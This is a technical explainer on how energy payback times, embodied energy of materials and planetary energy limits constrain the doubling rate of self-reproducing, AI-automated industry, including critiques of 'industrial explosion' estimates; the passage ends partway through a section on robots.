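# How energy supply, energy payback time and waste heat limit the growth of self-reproducing industry

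## Energy, doubling and the two kinds of limit

A self-reproducing industry is a set of machines, factories and power plants that together can make more of themselves. Today's industry needs human workers to do this, and their number limits how fast output can grow. If machines took over that work, physical limits would matter more. Energy is among the most basic of these limits. Every kilogram of steel, glass or silicon takes energy to make, and nearly all of that energy ends up as heat that must escape to the surroundings.

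### Energy, power and growth

Physicists measure energy in joules (J) and power, the rate at which energy flows, in watts (W). One watt is one joule per second, and a human body runs on roughly 100 watts. Electricity bills use the kilowatt-hour, the energy a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour, or 3.6 million joules (3.6 megajoules, MJ). World totals need larger units, the exajoule (EJ, 10¹⁸ joules) for a year's energy and the terawatt (TW, 10¹² watts) for power. One exajoule a year is a steady flow of about 0.032 TW.

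Self-copying things increase exponentially in number, because each new copy also makes copies. The growth rate λ is the fraction by which a quantity grows per unit of time when growth is continuous, so an amount N becomes N × e^(λt) after a time t. The doubling time is 0.693/λ, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. An industry that grows at 0.1 per day therefore doubles every 6.9 days. After ten days it is 2.7 times its original size, whereas it would only have doubled if the original machines had done all the building.

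The same arithmetic applies to slow growth. World energy demand has risen about sixfold in 75 years, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). That is an average growth rate of 0.024 per year, or one doubling every 29 years.

Embodied energy is all the energy used to make a thing, from mining the ore to final assembly, and is usually given in megajoules per kilogram. The energy payback time of a power plant is the time it needs to produce as much energy as was used to build it. *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 MJ to make and yields 10 MJ a day, so its payback time is ten days. Such a panel would deliver 116 watts on average. Real silicon panels in large solar farms have a payback time of about a year.

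Payback times and power totals depend on whether one counts electricity as primary energy, which includes the fuel heat a power station uses to make it, or as delivered electricity, which is about a third as much.

Nearly all the energy people use eventually turns into heat, called waste heat. Much of it appears at once, in engines, boilers and cooling towers. According to a foreword to the Energy Institute review, two-thirds of the world's energy supply currently escapes as heat without doing anything useful. The remaining third turns motors and lights rooms, and then friction, electrical resistance and the absorption of light convert it to heat. A small part stays as chemical energy in materials such as aluminium until the metal corrodes.

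### Limits on speed and limits on size

The energy payback time limits how fast an industry can double. If a solar panel takes ten days to generate the energy used to make it, an industry powered by such panels can grow by at most 0.1 per day, which means doubling every 6.9 days. It can grow that fast only if all its energy goes into making new panels and the rest of the industry needs none. This limit doesn't depend on the industry's size.

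Sunlight, land, fuel and heat limit how large the industry can become. Just under 200,000 TW of sunlight reaches the Earth. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* considers a design in which solar plants covering all the land would supply about 6,000 TW. Fuel is a finite stock, so an industry that burns it can run for a while at a power it cannot sustain. Heat is a limit because the Earth can radiate away what the industry releases only by getting warmer.

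Energy payback time limits how quickly an industry can grow, while energy supply limits how large it can become. Discussions of the subject often confuse these limits, for example by treating abundant sunlight as evidence that an industry can grow quickly.

The natural starting point for counting doublings is present world power use. The Energy Institute puts total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 EJ, an average of about 19 TW, up 1.7% on the year before. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts it at 655 EJ, or 20.8 TW, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) gives the year's growth as 1.3%. The two totals differ by about an eighth of a doubling, so 20 TW is close enough to either. Both are for primary energy, 86% of which comes from fossil fuels by the Energy Institute's count. An all-electric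 industry might do the same work with far less energy. If it needed only a third as much, it could double about one and a half more times before reaching the same power limit.

Growing from 20 TW to the 6,000 TW that fully covered land would supply means a 300-fold increase, or a little over eight doublings. That would take about sixteen years for an industry that doubled every two years, and about two months for one that doubled every week. Matching all the sunlight that reaches the planet, which no real industry could capture, would take about thirteen doublings from 20 TW. Starting small adds very little delay. On paper, a single kilowatt of panels growing at 0.1 per day would outgrow all the Earth's sunlight within eleven months, so growth at such rates can only be brief.

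### Where the question comes from

In the 1940s and 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could, in principle, build a copy of itself. In his best-known model, a machine in a "sea" of spare parts picks up components one by one, checks each against a tape of instructions, joins them into a duplicate and finally copies the tape. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, a NASA study edited by Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), points out a weakness of the model, which is that the parts come ready-made and free. The model also leaves out energy.

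The physicist Freeman Dyson brought energy into the discussion of self-reproducing machines in a 1970 lecture, quoted at length in Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). He imagined a desert automaton that would run on sunlight, extract silicon and aluminium from ordinary rock, and produce both electricity and the transmission lines to deliver it. The descendants of one machine could supply a hundred times the power output of the United States. Dyson argued that high capital cost had kept solar power small, and that a machine that builds itself would avoid this cost because "the rest comes free" given the prototype, the land and the sunshine.

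That may be true of money, but not of energy, because each generation of machines must still collect the energy for the next one. Dyson loosely guessed that an "egg machine" for developing countries would grow into a full set of basic industries within a few years. He also thought that the desert automaton would generate no waste heat, since it would only divert sunlight that would have warmed the desert air anyway. This is right only if the machines absorb no more sunlight than the ground beneath them did, and solar panels are generally darker than sand. By 1972, in the lecture that Dyson (2002) reprinted as *The World, The Flesh, and the Devil*, he expected such machines to play a modest part on Earth and to do their great works on the Moon, on Mars and among the asteroids, where they would "feed upon sunlight and rock".

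At a NASA workshop in June 1979, a group considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of machinery. As Freitas and Merkle recount, a factory that made only cells would need 6,000 years, while one that first made copies of itself would need fewer than 20. A summer study in 1980 sketched a 100-ton "seed" factory for the Moon, but NASA's next leadership declined to fund the work. Robert Frosch, the NASA administrator who had pressed for the study and had credited Dyson with the idea, wrote in 1983 that he knew of nobody still working on it seriously.

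Later work was sparse. In 1995, Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt returned to Dyson's desert setting with a design, also described by Freitas and Merkle, for a solar-powered colony of small robots that would double every three to six months. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculated that microscopic replicators would need about 20 months to consume the living world if they added no more than about 4°C of warming. In that scenario, heat limits the speed of growth as well as its size, because faster replicators release more heat every second.

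### The industrial explosion

The question came back in 2025 because of advances in artificial intelligence. The older proposals all assumed machines that could run mines and factories unattended, which nobody knew how to make, but that assumption now looks much less remote. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a note from the research organisation Forethought, argue that automated industry could come to double in days or weeks. They call the note rough and say that they are less confident than usual in its methods. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* uses US national accounts to estimate that a fully automated economy with today's technology could double in about a year, and Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes that case for general readers. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the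 case for weekly doubling and the limits that natural resources might set.

Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages. In the first, AI directs human labour. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems advise them in real time, redesign processes and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this raises output roughly tenfold, with factors of about 2 from better individual work, 3 from better-run firms, and 2 from people moving into manual jobs once AI does their office work. The gain happens only once because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

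Fully autonomous robot factories come next. Together, the machines in many factories can produce every type of machine they use, even if no single robot can copy itself. Growth then feeds on itself and can be described by a doubling time for robots and other equipment. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which atomic-scale machines build a wide range of structures. Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage to be faster because small things, such as bacteria, reproduce faster than large ones. A small object has more surface for its mass, so it can take in material more quickly.

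Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time of robot factories in two ways, assuming present-day equipment run by cheap and abundant AI. One starts from the value that a factory adds in a year, relative to the value of its buildings and machines. US manufacturing in 2022 added about 48 cents for every dollar of physical capital, so the capital could replace itself in about two years. Some corrections lengthen this figure, because complex factories often take more than a year to build and the calculation leaves out the cost of human labour. Round-the-clock operation shortens it, and so does better management, perhaps by a factor of two to four. Davidson and Hadshar settle on a year or less. They treat the payback time as the doubling time, which is slightly pessimistic. If all the output were immediately reinvested in new capital, a payback time of 2.1 years would allow a doubling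 every 1.4 years, ignoring wear.

The other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at the level of very good workers, would do the work of six people, worth $240,000 a year. It would cost around $100,000 to build, so it would pay for itself in five months. But that cost reflects factories that already exist, whose owners spread the expense of building them over perhaps ten years. A robot population that doubled every year would need new factories at the same pace and would have to recover their cost in one year. Hurried construction is also expensive. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years, and free AI labour in design and management lowers it to about one.

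Davidson and Hadshar rightly give this second method less weight, since so much of the answer comes from the corrections. Their estimates also differ, with about one year in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix's discussion. Either would be much faster than the last doubling of the world's stock of robots, which took six years.

The argument for much higher speeds rests on experience curves, the regular fall in a product's cost as producers make more of it. If robots become twice as easy to make, the growth rate doubles. In the studies that Davidson and Hadshar collect, halving costs takes about three doublings of output across the whole economy, between one and ten in chemicals, and only 0.2 for computer chips under Moore's law. They expect it to take between one and five for robots.

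The limits on size determine how far this process can run. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that robots as efficient as the human body, at 100 watts each, use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or 10,000 TW. That is enough power for 10¹⁴ robots. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots exist, so production could grow by a factor of a billion, or thirty doublings, and the doubling time would fall from one year to days or hours.

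The result depends heavily on the starting point. Humanoid robots are a new product, so almost all of their learning is still to come. Mines, smelters and power plants are old and already use most of the world's 20 TW, which is only nine doublings below the same 10,000 TW ceiling. The table shows the doubling time at the ceiling for both starting points, with an initial doubling time of one year.

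| Doublings of output needed to halve cost | Starting from 100,000 humanoid robots (Davidson and Hadshar) | Starting from 20 TW of world power use |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | a few days | about 3.5 months |
| 3 | a few hours | about 6.5 weeks |
| 1 | less than a second | about 17 hours |

Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a type of factory or infrastructure with a less favourable experience curve will hold back the rest if nothing can replace it. The right-hand column looks like the better guide for an industry that has to reproduce its mines and power plants along with its robots. Its middle row gives a doubling time of weeks, compared with hours in their column. The bottom row of their column gives a doubling time of less than a second, which is mainly evidence against extending an experience curve over nine orders of magnitude.

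Davidson and Hadshar also check what is physically possible by looking at animals, which are complex machines that reproduce. In ideal conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in about a day and rats in about six weeks, so they take days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time for machines. But flies and rats eat food in which plants have already stored the energy of sunlight, whereas a self-reproducing industry has to build its own collectors before it can use any. Microalgae are a closer comparison, since they live on light directly, and the fastest of them double every couple of hours. However, as *The AI industrial explosion part 4* notes, they generate no electricity and cannot hold a large rigid structure, so they could not power an economy. Davidson and Hadshar's estimates of speed include energy only through the prices of robots and factories. They consider it explicitly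 when they ask how many robots the Earth could support, but they never compare their doubling times with the payback time of the power plants that the industry would need.

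## The growth rate that an energy payback time allows

One line of algebra links a payback time to a doubling time. Suppose that an industry's power plants deliver a power P, and that each extra watt of output takes as much energy to build as one watt delivers during the payback time T. If all the output goes into building more plants, capacity grows by P/T per unit of time. Dividing that increase by P gives the growth rate:

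λ = 1/T

The doubling time is 0.693 T, so a payback time of one year allows an industry to double in about eight months at best.

One watt flowing for a year delivers 31.5 MJ, so a plant with a one-year payback time takes 31.5 MJ to build for each watt of its average output. The calculation uses average output because a solar panel reaches its advertised rated output only in full sun. The same panel at a site with half the sunshine has twice the payback time and supports half the growth rate.

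Many life-cycle assessments, which add up the energy used in making, running and scrapping a product, calculate payback time in primary energy. They count each joule of electricity from a panel as about three joules of fuel heat. This does not change the payback time if the panel factory runs on electricity, because its inputs are multiplied by the same factor. If the factory burns fuel for heat, that fuel is not multiplied, so the payback time comes out shorter. An industry that replaced this fuel with electric heat, joule for joule, could have a payback time up to three times the published one.

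### The solar breeder

*Energy Requirement for the Production of Silicon Solar Arrays* (Lindmayer, Wihl and colleagues, 1977), a study by the panel maker Solarex for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, modelled a "solar breeder", a panel factory that runs on its own panels. It put the payback time of a 1977 panel at 6.4 years, compared with an estimated 40 years for panels made for spacecraft. The goal was to cut this to one year. By the simple bound, 6.4 years would allow a doubling every 4.4 years.

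Their worked example was a factory that sells every panel it makes and never grows. Making the factory's own array took energy, which the sold panels offset as they run. If the factory makes all its materials and equipment itself, it breaks even on energy after 1.4 payback times. This rises towards two payback times as more of the energy comes from outside, in purchased materials and machines. After five payback times, such a factory has sold five arrays' worth of panels. If it had kept them all and expanded, it would have grown 148-fold.

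Lindmayer and colleagues thought the equations for a growing factory were too complex to solve by hand, so they wrote a computer program. It simulated up to nine production steps day by day, with varying weather, batteries and stocks of half-finished goods. Later writers went back to using equations. Gusdorf's *Energy paybacks and renewable breeders* (1992) treated the breeder both as a plant someone might build and as a way to analyse any energy source, and pointed out problems with equations that earlier writers had used.

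### Reinvesting only part of the output

No real industry can put all its energy into power plants. If a share f of the output goes into building more of them, the growth rate falls to

λ = f/T

With a one-year energy payback time, an industry that reinvests 20% of its output doubles in 3.5 years, compared with eight months if it reinvests everything. To grow at a rate λ, an energy industry with payback time T must reinvest a share f = λT of its output. World energy demand has grown at about 2.4% per year, so sustaining that growth would take only 2.4% of output if every plant had a one-year payback time.

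Pearce (2008), in *Thermodynamic limitations to nuclear energy deployment as a greenhouse gas mitigation technology*, used this relation to ask how fast nuclear power could expand and still supply surplus energy. If plants have a payback time of five years and capacity grows by 20% a year, building new plants uses all the energy that existing plants generate, an effect Pearce called cannibalisation. No Tech Magazine's *Energy cannibalism* (2012) gives the general rule that a technology must grow more slowly than the inverse of its payback time to reduce greenhouse gas emissions.

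Pearce calculated that nuclear power would have to grow by 10.5% a year between 2010 and 2050 to replace fossil fuels and meet new demand. With a ten-year payback, the limit would be 10%, so the programme would yield no net energy. But Pearce's payback time counts all the energy a plant needs over its life, including mining, enrichment and waste disposal. Much of that energy is needed only once the plant is running, and the plant can supply it from its own output. Only the energy needed before the plant starts running slows the construction of the next one. Kessides and Wade (2010), in *Towards a Sustainable Global Energy Supply Infrastructure*, count operating energy separately and arrive at a nuclear payback time of about six weeks. The two studies also use different data, but their definitions would give different payback times even from the same data.

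In 2013, R&D World reported an analysis by Michael Dale of Stanford University, who found that the world's solar panels had probably just begun to generate more electricity than the industry used to make new ones. At the payback time of that period, for solar to supply 10% of the world's electricity by 2020, the industry would have had to use about 9% of the world's electricity to make new modules, reinvesting nine-tenths of its output.

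### Plants that wear out

Plants also have a limited life, though this matters less than one might expect because most plants in a fast-growing industry are young. If every plant lasts for a time L, those past retirement age make up a fraction e^(−λL) of all the capacity that the industry has ever built. Only the rest still works, so

λT = 1 − e^(−λL)

An industry grows at 58% of the simple bound if its plants last 1.5 payback times, 80% if they last two, 94% if they last three and 99% if they last five. Plants that wear out within one payback time cannot support any growth. With a reinvested share f, the right-hand side is multiplied by f, and growth requires a lifetime longer than T/f.

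D. P. Grimmer, one of the first to analyse the expansion of solar power in energy terms, concluded that solar equipment should have both a short payback time and a long life. This helps get as much energy as possible from each panel, but a long life adds little to the speed of growth. For example, a panel with a 25-year life and an energy payback time of one year returns 25 times the energy invested in it, while a panel with an 18-month life and a payback time of six months returns only three times. Yet an industry built on the short-lived panels could double every 4.4 months, compared with 8.3 months for the long-lived ones.

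### Delays between spending energy and getting it back

Builders must spend energy on a plant before it produces anything. If the lag between the two is τ, the plants that start up today were paid for by the smaller industry of a time τ ago, and the growth equation becomes

λT × e^(λτ) = 1

When the payback time and the lag are both ten days, the industry doubles in about 12 days instead of seven. The lag matters more as the payback time gets shorter:

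| Payback time | Doubling time with no lag | Doubling time with a ten-day lag |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 69 days | 76 days |
| 10 days | 6.9 days | 12 days |
| 1 day | 17 hours | 4 days |
| 0.1 days | 1.7 hours | 2 days |

Cutting the energy payback time a hundredfold, from ten days to 0.1 days, makes the industry grow only six times faster. At that point, engineers would gain more by building and delivering plants faster than by reducing the energy needed to build them.

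Real projects spend energy over a period, so the factor e^(λτ) becomes an average over all the energy spent, and energy spent very early counts for more than its share. Suppose again that the payback time is ten days, with half the energy spent 20 days ahead and half at the last moment. The average lag is still ten days, but the doubling time is 13.3 days, compared with 12.2 days if all the energy is spent ten days ahead.

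### How the corrections affect real power plants

Kessides and Wade combined the reinvested share, plant lifetime and construction time in one model and applied it to several kinds of power plant. The table gives their results for a lifetime of 30 years and a reinvested share of 20%. Their data come from a 2002 report by the International Energy Agency, based on plants and engineering estimates in Japan, so the wind and solar rows are out of date.

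| Plant type | Lifetime energy returned per unit invested | Payback time (years) | Construction time (years) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 6 | 0.15 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Nuclear | 24 | 0.11 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Hydroelectric | 50 | 0.45 | 4 | 3.3 |
| Wind | 6 | 3.39 | 1 | 28.5 |
| Solar panels | 5 | 4.76 | 1 | 82.9 |

Coal and wind return the same amount of energy per unit of energy invested over their lifetimes, but coal capacity could double about 20 times as fast. A coal plant uses 16% of its gross output for mining and transport and only 0.4% to repay its construction, while a wind turbine uses 6% for running costs and nearly 11% to repay its construction. The journal version, *Deriving an Improved Dynamic EROI to Provide Better Information for Energy Planners*, makes this its main argument. The standard measures of energy return treat a joule spent before start-up the same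 as a joule spent 20 years later, so they cannot show how fast a technology could expand. The coal figures leave out the energy in the coal itself, so they indicate how fast capacity could grow only while there is coal to burn.

For nuclear power, construction time matters most. If plants could be built instantly, a payback time of 0.11 years and a reinvested share of 20% would allow output to double in less than five months. With a six-year construction period, the lag equation gives a doubling time of 1.7 years if builders spend the energy evenly over the period and 2.3 years if they spend it all at the start, so a doubling time of 1.5 years is slightly optimistic.

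The model errs in the opposite direction for wind and solar because it retires one-thirtieth of all capacity every year, as if a new turbine were as likely to wear out as an old one. If every plant instead ran for exactly 30 years and started operating one year after its builders spent the energy, the doubling time would be about 18 years for wind and 46 years for solar.

Better technology has changed the results much more. Kessides and Wade get a doubling time of 4.8 years for wind, using a payback time of just under a year from studies of wind farms up to 2007. Solar panels with today's payback time of about a year could double their capacity in roughly four years if a fifth of their output went into making more panels.

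### Factories need energy too

So far, the payback time has included only the energy that goes directly into a power plant, such as the energy to smelt its metal and make its glass. Building the smelters and glassworks also took energy. This energy is almost negligible in ordinary life-cycle assessments, because it is spread over decades of a factory's output. It matters in a fast-growing industry, because the average age of the factories is only 1/λ, or ten days at a growth rate of 0.1 per day.

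For example, a machine that took 1,000 MJ to build might make ten parts a day, each needing 10 MJ of direct energy. Spread over ten years of output, the energy used to build the machine adds less than 0.03 MJ to each part. If the stock of such machines grows at 0.1 per day, however, building them adds 10 MJ to each part, which doubles the energy needed per part. The machine's plant breakeven time, the time it must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that built it, is ten days, which is also the average age of the machines at this growth rate. Whenever these two times are equal, building the machines adds as much energy to each part as direct use does.

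A process with a breakeven time b therefore costs 1 + λb times its direct energy. Adding up all the processes needed to build a power plant gives a payback time of T₀ + Bλ. Here T₀ is the payback time if factories were free, and B is the sum, over all the processes, of each one's direct contribution to the payback time multiplied by its breakeven time. Putting this into λT = 1 gives a quadratic equation:

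Bλ² + T₀λ − 1 = 0

Its positive solution is λ = (√(T₀² + 4B) − T₀)/(2B). If T₀ is ten days and every process has a breakeven time of 15 days, B is 150 days². The doubling time is then 12.6 days, compared with 6.9 days if B were zero, and factories take 45% of the energy.

Adding a lag of five days on all the energy spent raises this doubling time to 14.9 days, and a reinvested share of 80% raises it to 17.1 days. An industry with a payback time of ten days would need about two and a half weeks to double, even under quite generous assumptions.

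### Machines that use little power

The quadratic equation includes the factories that make power plants, but not the factories that make those factories. A simpler way to include everything is to start from the machines that use the power. Each new watt of supply needs a watt's worth of machines to put it to work. If a machine embodies ε joules per kilogram and draws p watts per kilogram, then each watt needs 1/p kilograms of machines, which cost ε/p joules. This has the same effect as a longer payback time:

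λ = 1/(T + ε/p)

A machine that embodies 100 MJ/kg and draws 10 W/kg adds 116 days to the energy payback time. Even if the power plants took no energy to build, an industry made entirely of such machines could not double in less than 80 days.

The added term ε/p is the breakeven time, here applied to all the industry's uses of power. In the example with a T₀ of ten days and a breakeven time of 15 days, including every generation of factories raises the doubling time from 12.6 to 17.3 days. If different machines share the power, each contributes its own ε/p multiplied by its share. Furnaces and electrolysis cells add little because they draw a lot of power for their weight. Robots draw much less for their weight and can add a lot if they use a large share of the power.

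Davidson and Hadshar imagine 10¹⁴ robots that use 100 watts each and take up all of a 10,000 TW supply. If each robot weighed 70 kg and embodied 100 MJ/kg, the whole supply would take 810 days to provide the energy for a second set of robots. The population could not double in less than about a year and a half, whereas they expect it to double in days or hours. To double every week, each robot would have to embody less than 90 MJ, or about 1.2 MJ/kg, which is far less than the energy needed to make steel. Robots could still multiply quickly while they used only a small part of the industry's power, or if they used much more power per kilogram than human bodies do.

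### An upper limit on speed

Partial reinvestment, equipment wear, delays and the need to build factories all reduce the growth rate. An estimate that leaves out any of them is too high, so 1/T, which leaves out all of them, is an upper limit even when their sizes are unknown. This limit applies to a particular design, and a lighter panel or a better manufacturing process raises it.

An industry can exceed the limit for a time if it gets energy from elsewhere. By the older data of Kessides and Wade, wind power that reinvested all its output could have grown by 23% a year. Actual capacity grew by 28% to 42% a year from 1998 to 2002, using energy from fossil-fuel and nuclear plants. If the world's present 20 TW, along with the output of the new plants, all went into building power plants with a one-year payback, the new plants would match the old supply in about eight months, ignoring the difference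 between fuel heat and electricity. Starting from one gigawatt without outside energy, they would need almost ten years. Once an industry produces much more energy than it gets from outside, it can grow no faster than about 1/T.

An industry may grow more slowly than this limit allows, because energy is only one of the things it must make to expand. Steel mills need steel and machine tools need machine tools, so each of these products has its own payback time, and the longest one limits growth.

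## What a kilogram of material or machinery costs in energy

Payback and breakeven times depend on how much energy it takes to make things. Much of that energy goes into materials, so an estimate for a power plant or a robot starts with the energy needed to produce each kilogram of its steel, copper and plastic.

### How analysts measure embodied energy

The direct method is to divide the measured fuel and electricity that a steelworks uses in a year by the tonnes of steel it makes. The analyst then does the same for the mines, quarries and coke ovens that supply it, and for their suppliers. Life-cycle assessment is the standard form of this calculation, and ISO 14040 and 14044 set its rules. The result depends on which stages the analyst includes. A "cradle-to-gate" assessment runs from raw materials to the delivery of the finished product. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) applies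 this boundary to the manufacture of Google's AI computers. A "cradle-to-grave" assessment adds use and disposal.

Sums of process data tend to underestimate the energy used because nobody can trace every supplier. Input-output tables, which record what each sector of the economy buys from every other sector, leave out much less. But they measure purchases in dollars and give one average for a whole sector, so a specialised machine gets the same energy figure per dollar as cheaper machines from that sector.

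The energy needed to make a kilogram of metal can also depend heavily on whether it comes from ore or scrap. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) gives separate figures for new and recycled steel, aluminium and polypropylene. Recycling matters a great deal to a mature economy, but a fast-growing one has little scrap relative to the metal it needs. If an industry doubles every month and its machines last a year, the machines it scraps today were built when its production rate was 1/4,096 of today's, so nearly all its metal has to come from ore.

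The energy figure for aluminium depends strongly on whether electricity is counted directly or as the primary energy used to generate it. A smelter passes an electric current through aluminium oxide dissolved in a molten salt. Each aluminium atom needs three electrons, so a kilogram takes 10.7 million coulombs of charge. At a typical 4.2 volts, with 94% of the current producing metal, that comes to 48 MJ of electricity. Refining the ore, making the carbon electrodes and other steps bring the total to about 76 MJ/kg. Counted as primary energy, the total is about 170 MJ/kg. Handbooks usually report primary energy, as do Michael Ashby's widely used materials data, so their figures for aluminium are much higher.

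The table gives estimates from a 2026 design for a solar power grid that could reproduce quickly. They count electricity as delivered, which is the right convention for an all-electric industry. The last column gives the thermodynamic floor, the least energy physically needed to make each material from its natural raw materials.

| Material | Today's processes (MJ/kg) | Thermodynamic floor (MJ/kg) |
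|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.8 | close to zero |
| Carbon steel | 12–13 | 6.6 |
| Common plastics | 28–29 | 16–17.5 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |
| Silicon power switches | 66 | 8 |
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Nickel, as a fine mesh | 135 | below zero |

The floor for plastics matches the energy needed to make them from carbon and water, assuming the carbon takes no energy to obtain. The floor would be much higher for an industry that had to extract its carbon from the air. The silicon row covers complete switches, which must be mostly packaging by weight, because the floor for pure silicon made from quartz is about 30 MJ/kg.

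### The thermodynamic floor

Iron ore is mostly iron oxide, and making iron means removing the oxygen. The least work this takes at a given temperature and pressure is the change in Gibbs free energy. Splitting one mole of haematite (Fe₂O₃) into iron and oxygen takes at least 742 kilojoules and yields 112 grams of iron, so the minimum is 6.6 MJ per kilogram of iron. Steelmaking at 13 MJ/kg uses about twice that.

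The same calculation for aluminium oxide gives a minimum of 1,582 kilojoules for 54 grams of metal, or 29 MJ/kg. This is over four times the minimum for iron because aluminium binds oxygen more tightly and its atoms are lighter, so a kilogram contains about twice as many.

For both metals, the best plants use no more than about twice the floor, according to figures Worrell and colleagues compiled in 2008. That ratio has barely changed in decades of engineering effort. Average plants use a little more, and the table's 76 MJ/kg for aluminium is 2.6 times the floor. Most of the 123 materials in Ashby's 2021 data have floors between a few megajoules and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram.

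A real plant uses more than the minimum energy because a reaction that runs at exactly the minimum runs infinitely slowly. Furnaces also have to heat the ore and melt the metal, and some of that heat escapes. Extra heat exchangers can recover part of it, but they take energy to build. In a slow-growing economy, they can be worth building even if they take years to save that much energy. In an industry growing at a rate λ, they help only if they save their own embodied energy within a time 1/λ, which is 43 days for an industry that doubles every month. A fast-growing industry might therefore use less efficient plants than the best ones running today.

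Gutowski, Sahni and colleagues (2013), in *The Energy Required to Produce Materials*, examined whether the energy used to make steel, cement, paper, plastics and aluminium, which dominate global energy use in materials production, could be halved by 2050 while output doubled. This would require a 75% cut in energy per kilogram. They ignored cost and began by assuming that every plant in the world adopted the best available technology. Even their most aggressive scenario cut energy per kilogram by only about 50%, according to MIT News.

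A cut of that size would halve the energy payback time of a power plant and so halve the shortest doubling time, but it would not shorten a doubling time from months to days. To do that, engineers would have to use less material. They can reduce mass much further, because the thickness of a layer of material can vary by a factor of thousands, while the energy needed to make a kilogram of most solid materials varies by a factor of only about ten.

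### Why copper and titanium stay far above the floor

The theoretical minimum energy for making copper is negative, because most copper ore is a sulphide and turning its sulphur into sulphuric acid releases more energy than freeing the metal consumes. In practice copper takes 37 MJ/kg because its ore is so dilute. Miners process roughly 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, and they have to crush and grind nearly all of it finely enough to free the grains of ore. If handling and grinding took only 0.1 MJ per kilogram of rock, that alone would add 20 MJ to each kilogram of copper.

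The thermodynamic minimum for separating copper atoms scattered evenly through rock at that concentration is only about 0.25 MJ/kg of copper. But nobody knows how to do it with anywhere near that little energy, and the energy needed grows as miners move to poorer ores. An industry that expanded copper production a hundredfold would probably need more energy per kilogram.

Titanium is abundant, and the minimum energy needed to produce it is only about 19 MJ/kg, less than for aluminium. But hot titanium absorbs oxygen and nitrogen and turns brittle, so producers convert the ore to a chloride and then remove the chlorine with magnesium in sealed batches. This process uses several hundred MJ/kg of primary energy. Every attempt to replace it has failed, so a large gap between actual energy use and the minimum doesn't mean that the gap will soon close.

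### From materials to machines

There is much less evidence on machines than on materials. Hertwich, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Critical Review of Climate and Resource Costs and Benefits of Machinery*, report that about a third of all metals go into machinery and equipment, and that making them causes 5% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. They call machinery the least researched major part of material consumption. Most existing studies report emissions but not energy, so figures in MJ/kg often have to be calculated.

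Machine tools are a good place to start, because a self-reproducing industry needs them to make nearly everything else. Schischke, Hohwieler and colleagues (2012), in *Energy-Using Product Group Analysis*, a report for the European Commission, listed the materials in a large computer-controlled milling centre. Multiplying each mass by the energy costs above gives the energy in its materials:

| Material | Mass (kg) | Energy cost (MJ/kg) | Energy (GJ) |
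|---|---|---|---|
| Cast iron, steel and magnetic ferrite | 24,820 | 13 | 322.7 |
| Copper and brass | 704 | 37 | 26.0 |
| Aluminium | 165 | 76 | 12.5 |
| Plastics and rubber | 70 | 28 | 2.0 |
| Total | 25,759 | 14 | 363.2 |

The calculation treats cast iron as if it were steel and ignores 16 kg of window glass. It also leaves out the sheet steel that the makers discard as offcuts, about 15% of the total, which would add some 5 GJ. Copper makes up less than 3% of the weight but accounts for 7% of the energy.

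Casting, cutting and assembly also take energy, though they add little for simple products. For a power line, drawing wire, extruding aluminium and fabricating steel towers add about an eighth to the energy embodied in the materials. Cars need more work. BMW reported using 2.17 megawatt-hours for each vehicle it made in 2017, according to the data site Wikirate. That is 7.8 GJ, or about 5 MJ/kg for a car weighing 1.5 tonnes. If such a car contains 1,000 kg of steel, 150 kg of aluminium, 200 kg of plastics and rubber and 25 kg of copper, its materials embody about 31 GJ, and the work in BMW's plants adds a quarter. The true share of fabrication must be larger, because suppliers make many of the parts.

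If fabrication also adds 5 MJ/kg to the milling centre, the machine embodies about 19 MJ/kg, or 490 GJ in all. Schischke and colleagues estimate that it uses 17.4 terajoules (TJ, 10¹² joules) of primary energy over its 12-year life, most of it for running the machine. That is roughly 0.48 TJ of delivered electricity a year, so at two shifts a day the machine takes about a year to use as much energy as went into building it. Running around the clock would cut this to about six months.

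The breakeven time depends heavily on how much the machine is used. *Environmental Analysis of Milling Machine Tool Use in Various Manufacturing Environments* compares a light manual mill with a heavier automatic one in a community shop, a job shop that takes small orders, and a commercial factory. Running the mills caused most of the emissions in all three, but manufacture was a significant part in the job shop, which uses its machines less efficiently. The heavier mill also took more energy to make.

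### Robots and chips

*Impact of Cycle Time and Payload of an Industrial Robot* (Stuhlenmiller, Weyand and colleagues, 2021) assesses the UR5, a small robot arm. The manufacturer doesn't publish a list of the arm's materials, so the researchers divided it into joints and links and estimated what each contained. The estimated masses add up to about 19 kg for the arm, plus 15 kg for the controller. Making both emits the equivalent of 462 kg of carbon dioxide, almost a third of it from the controller.

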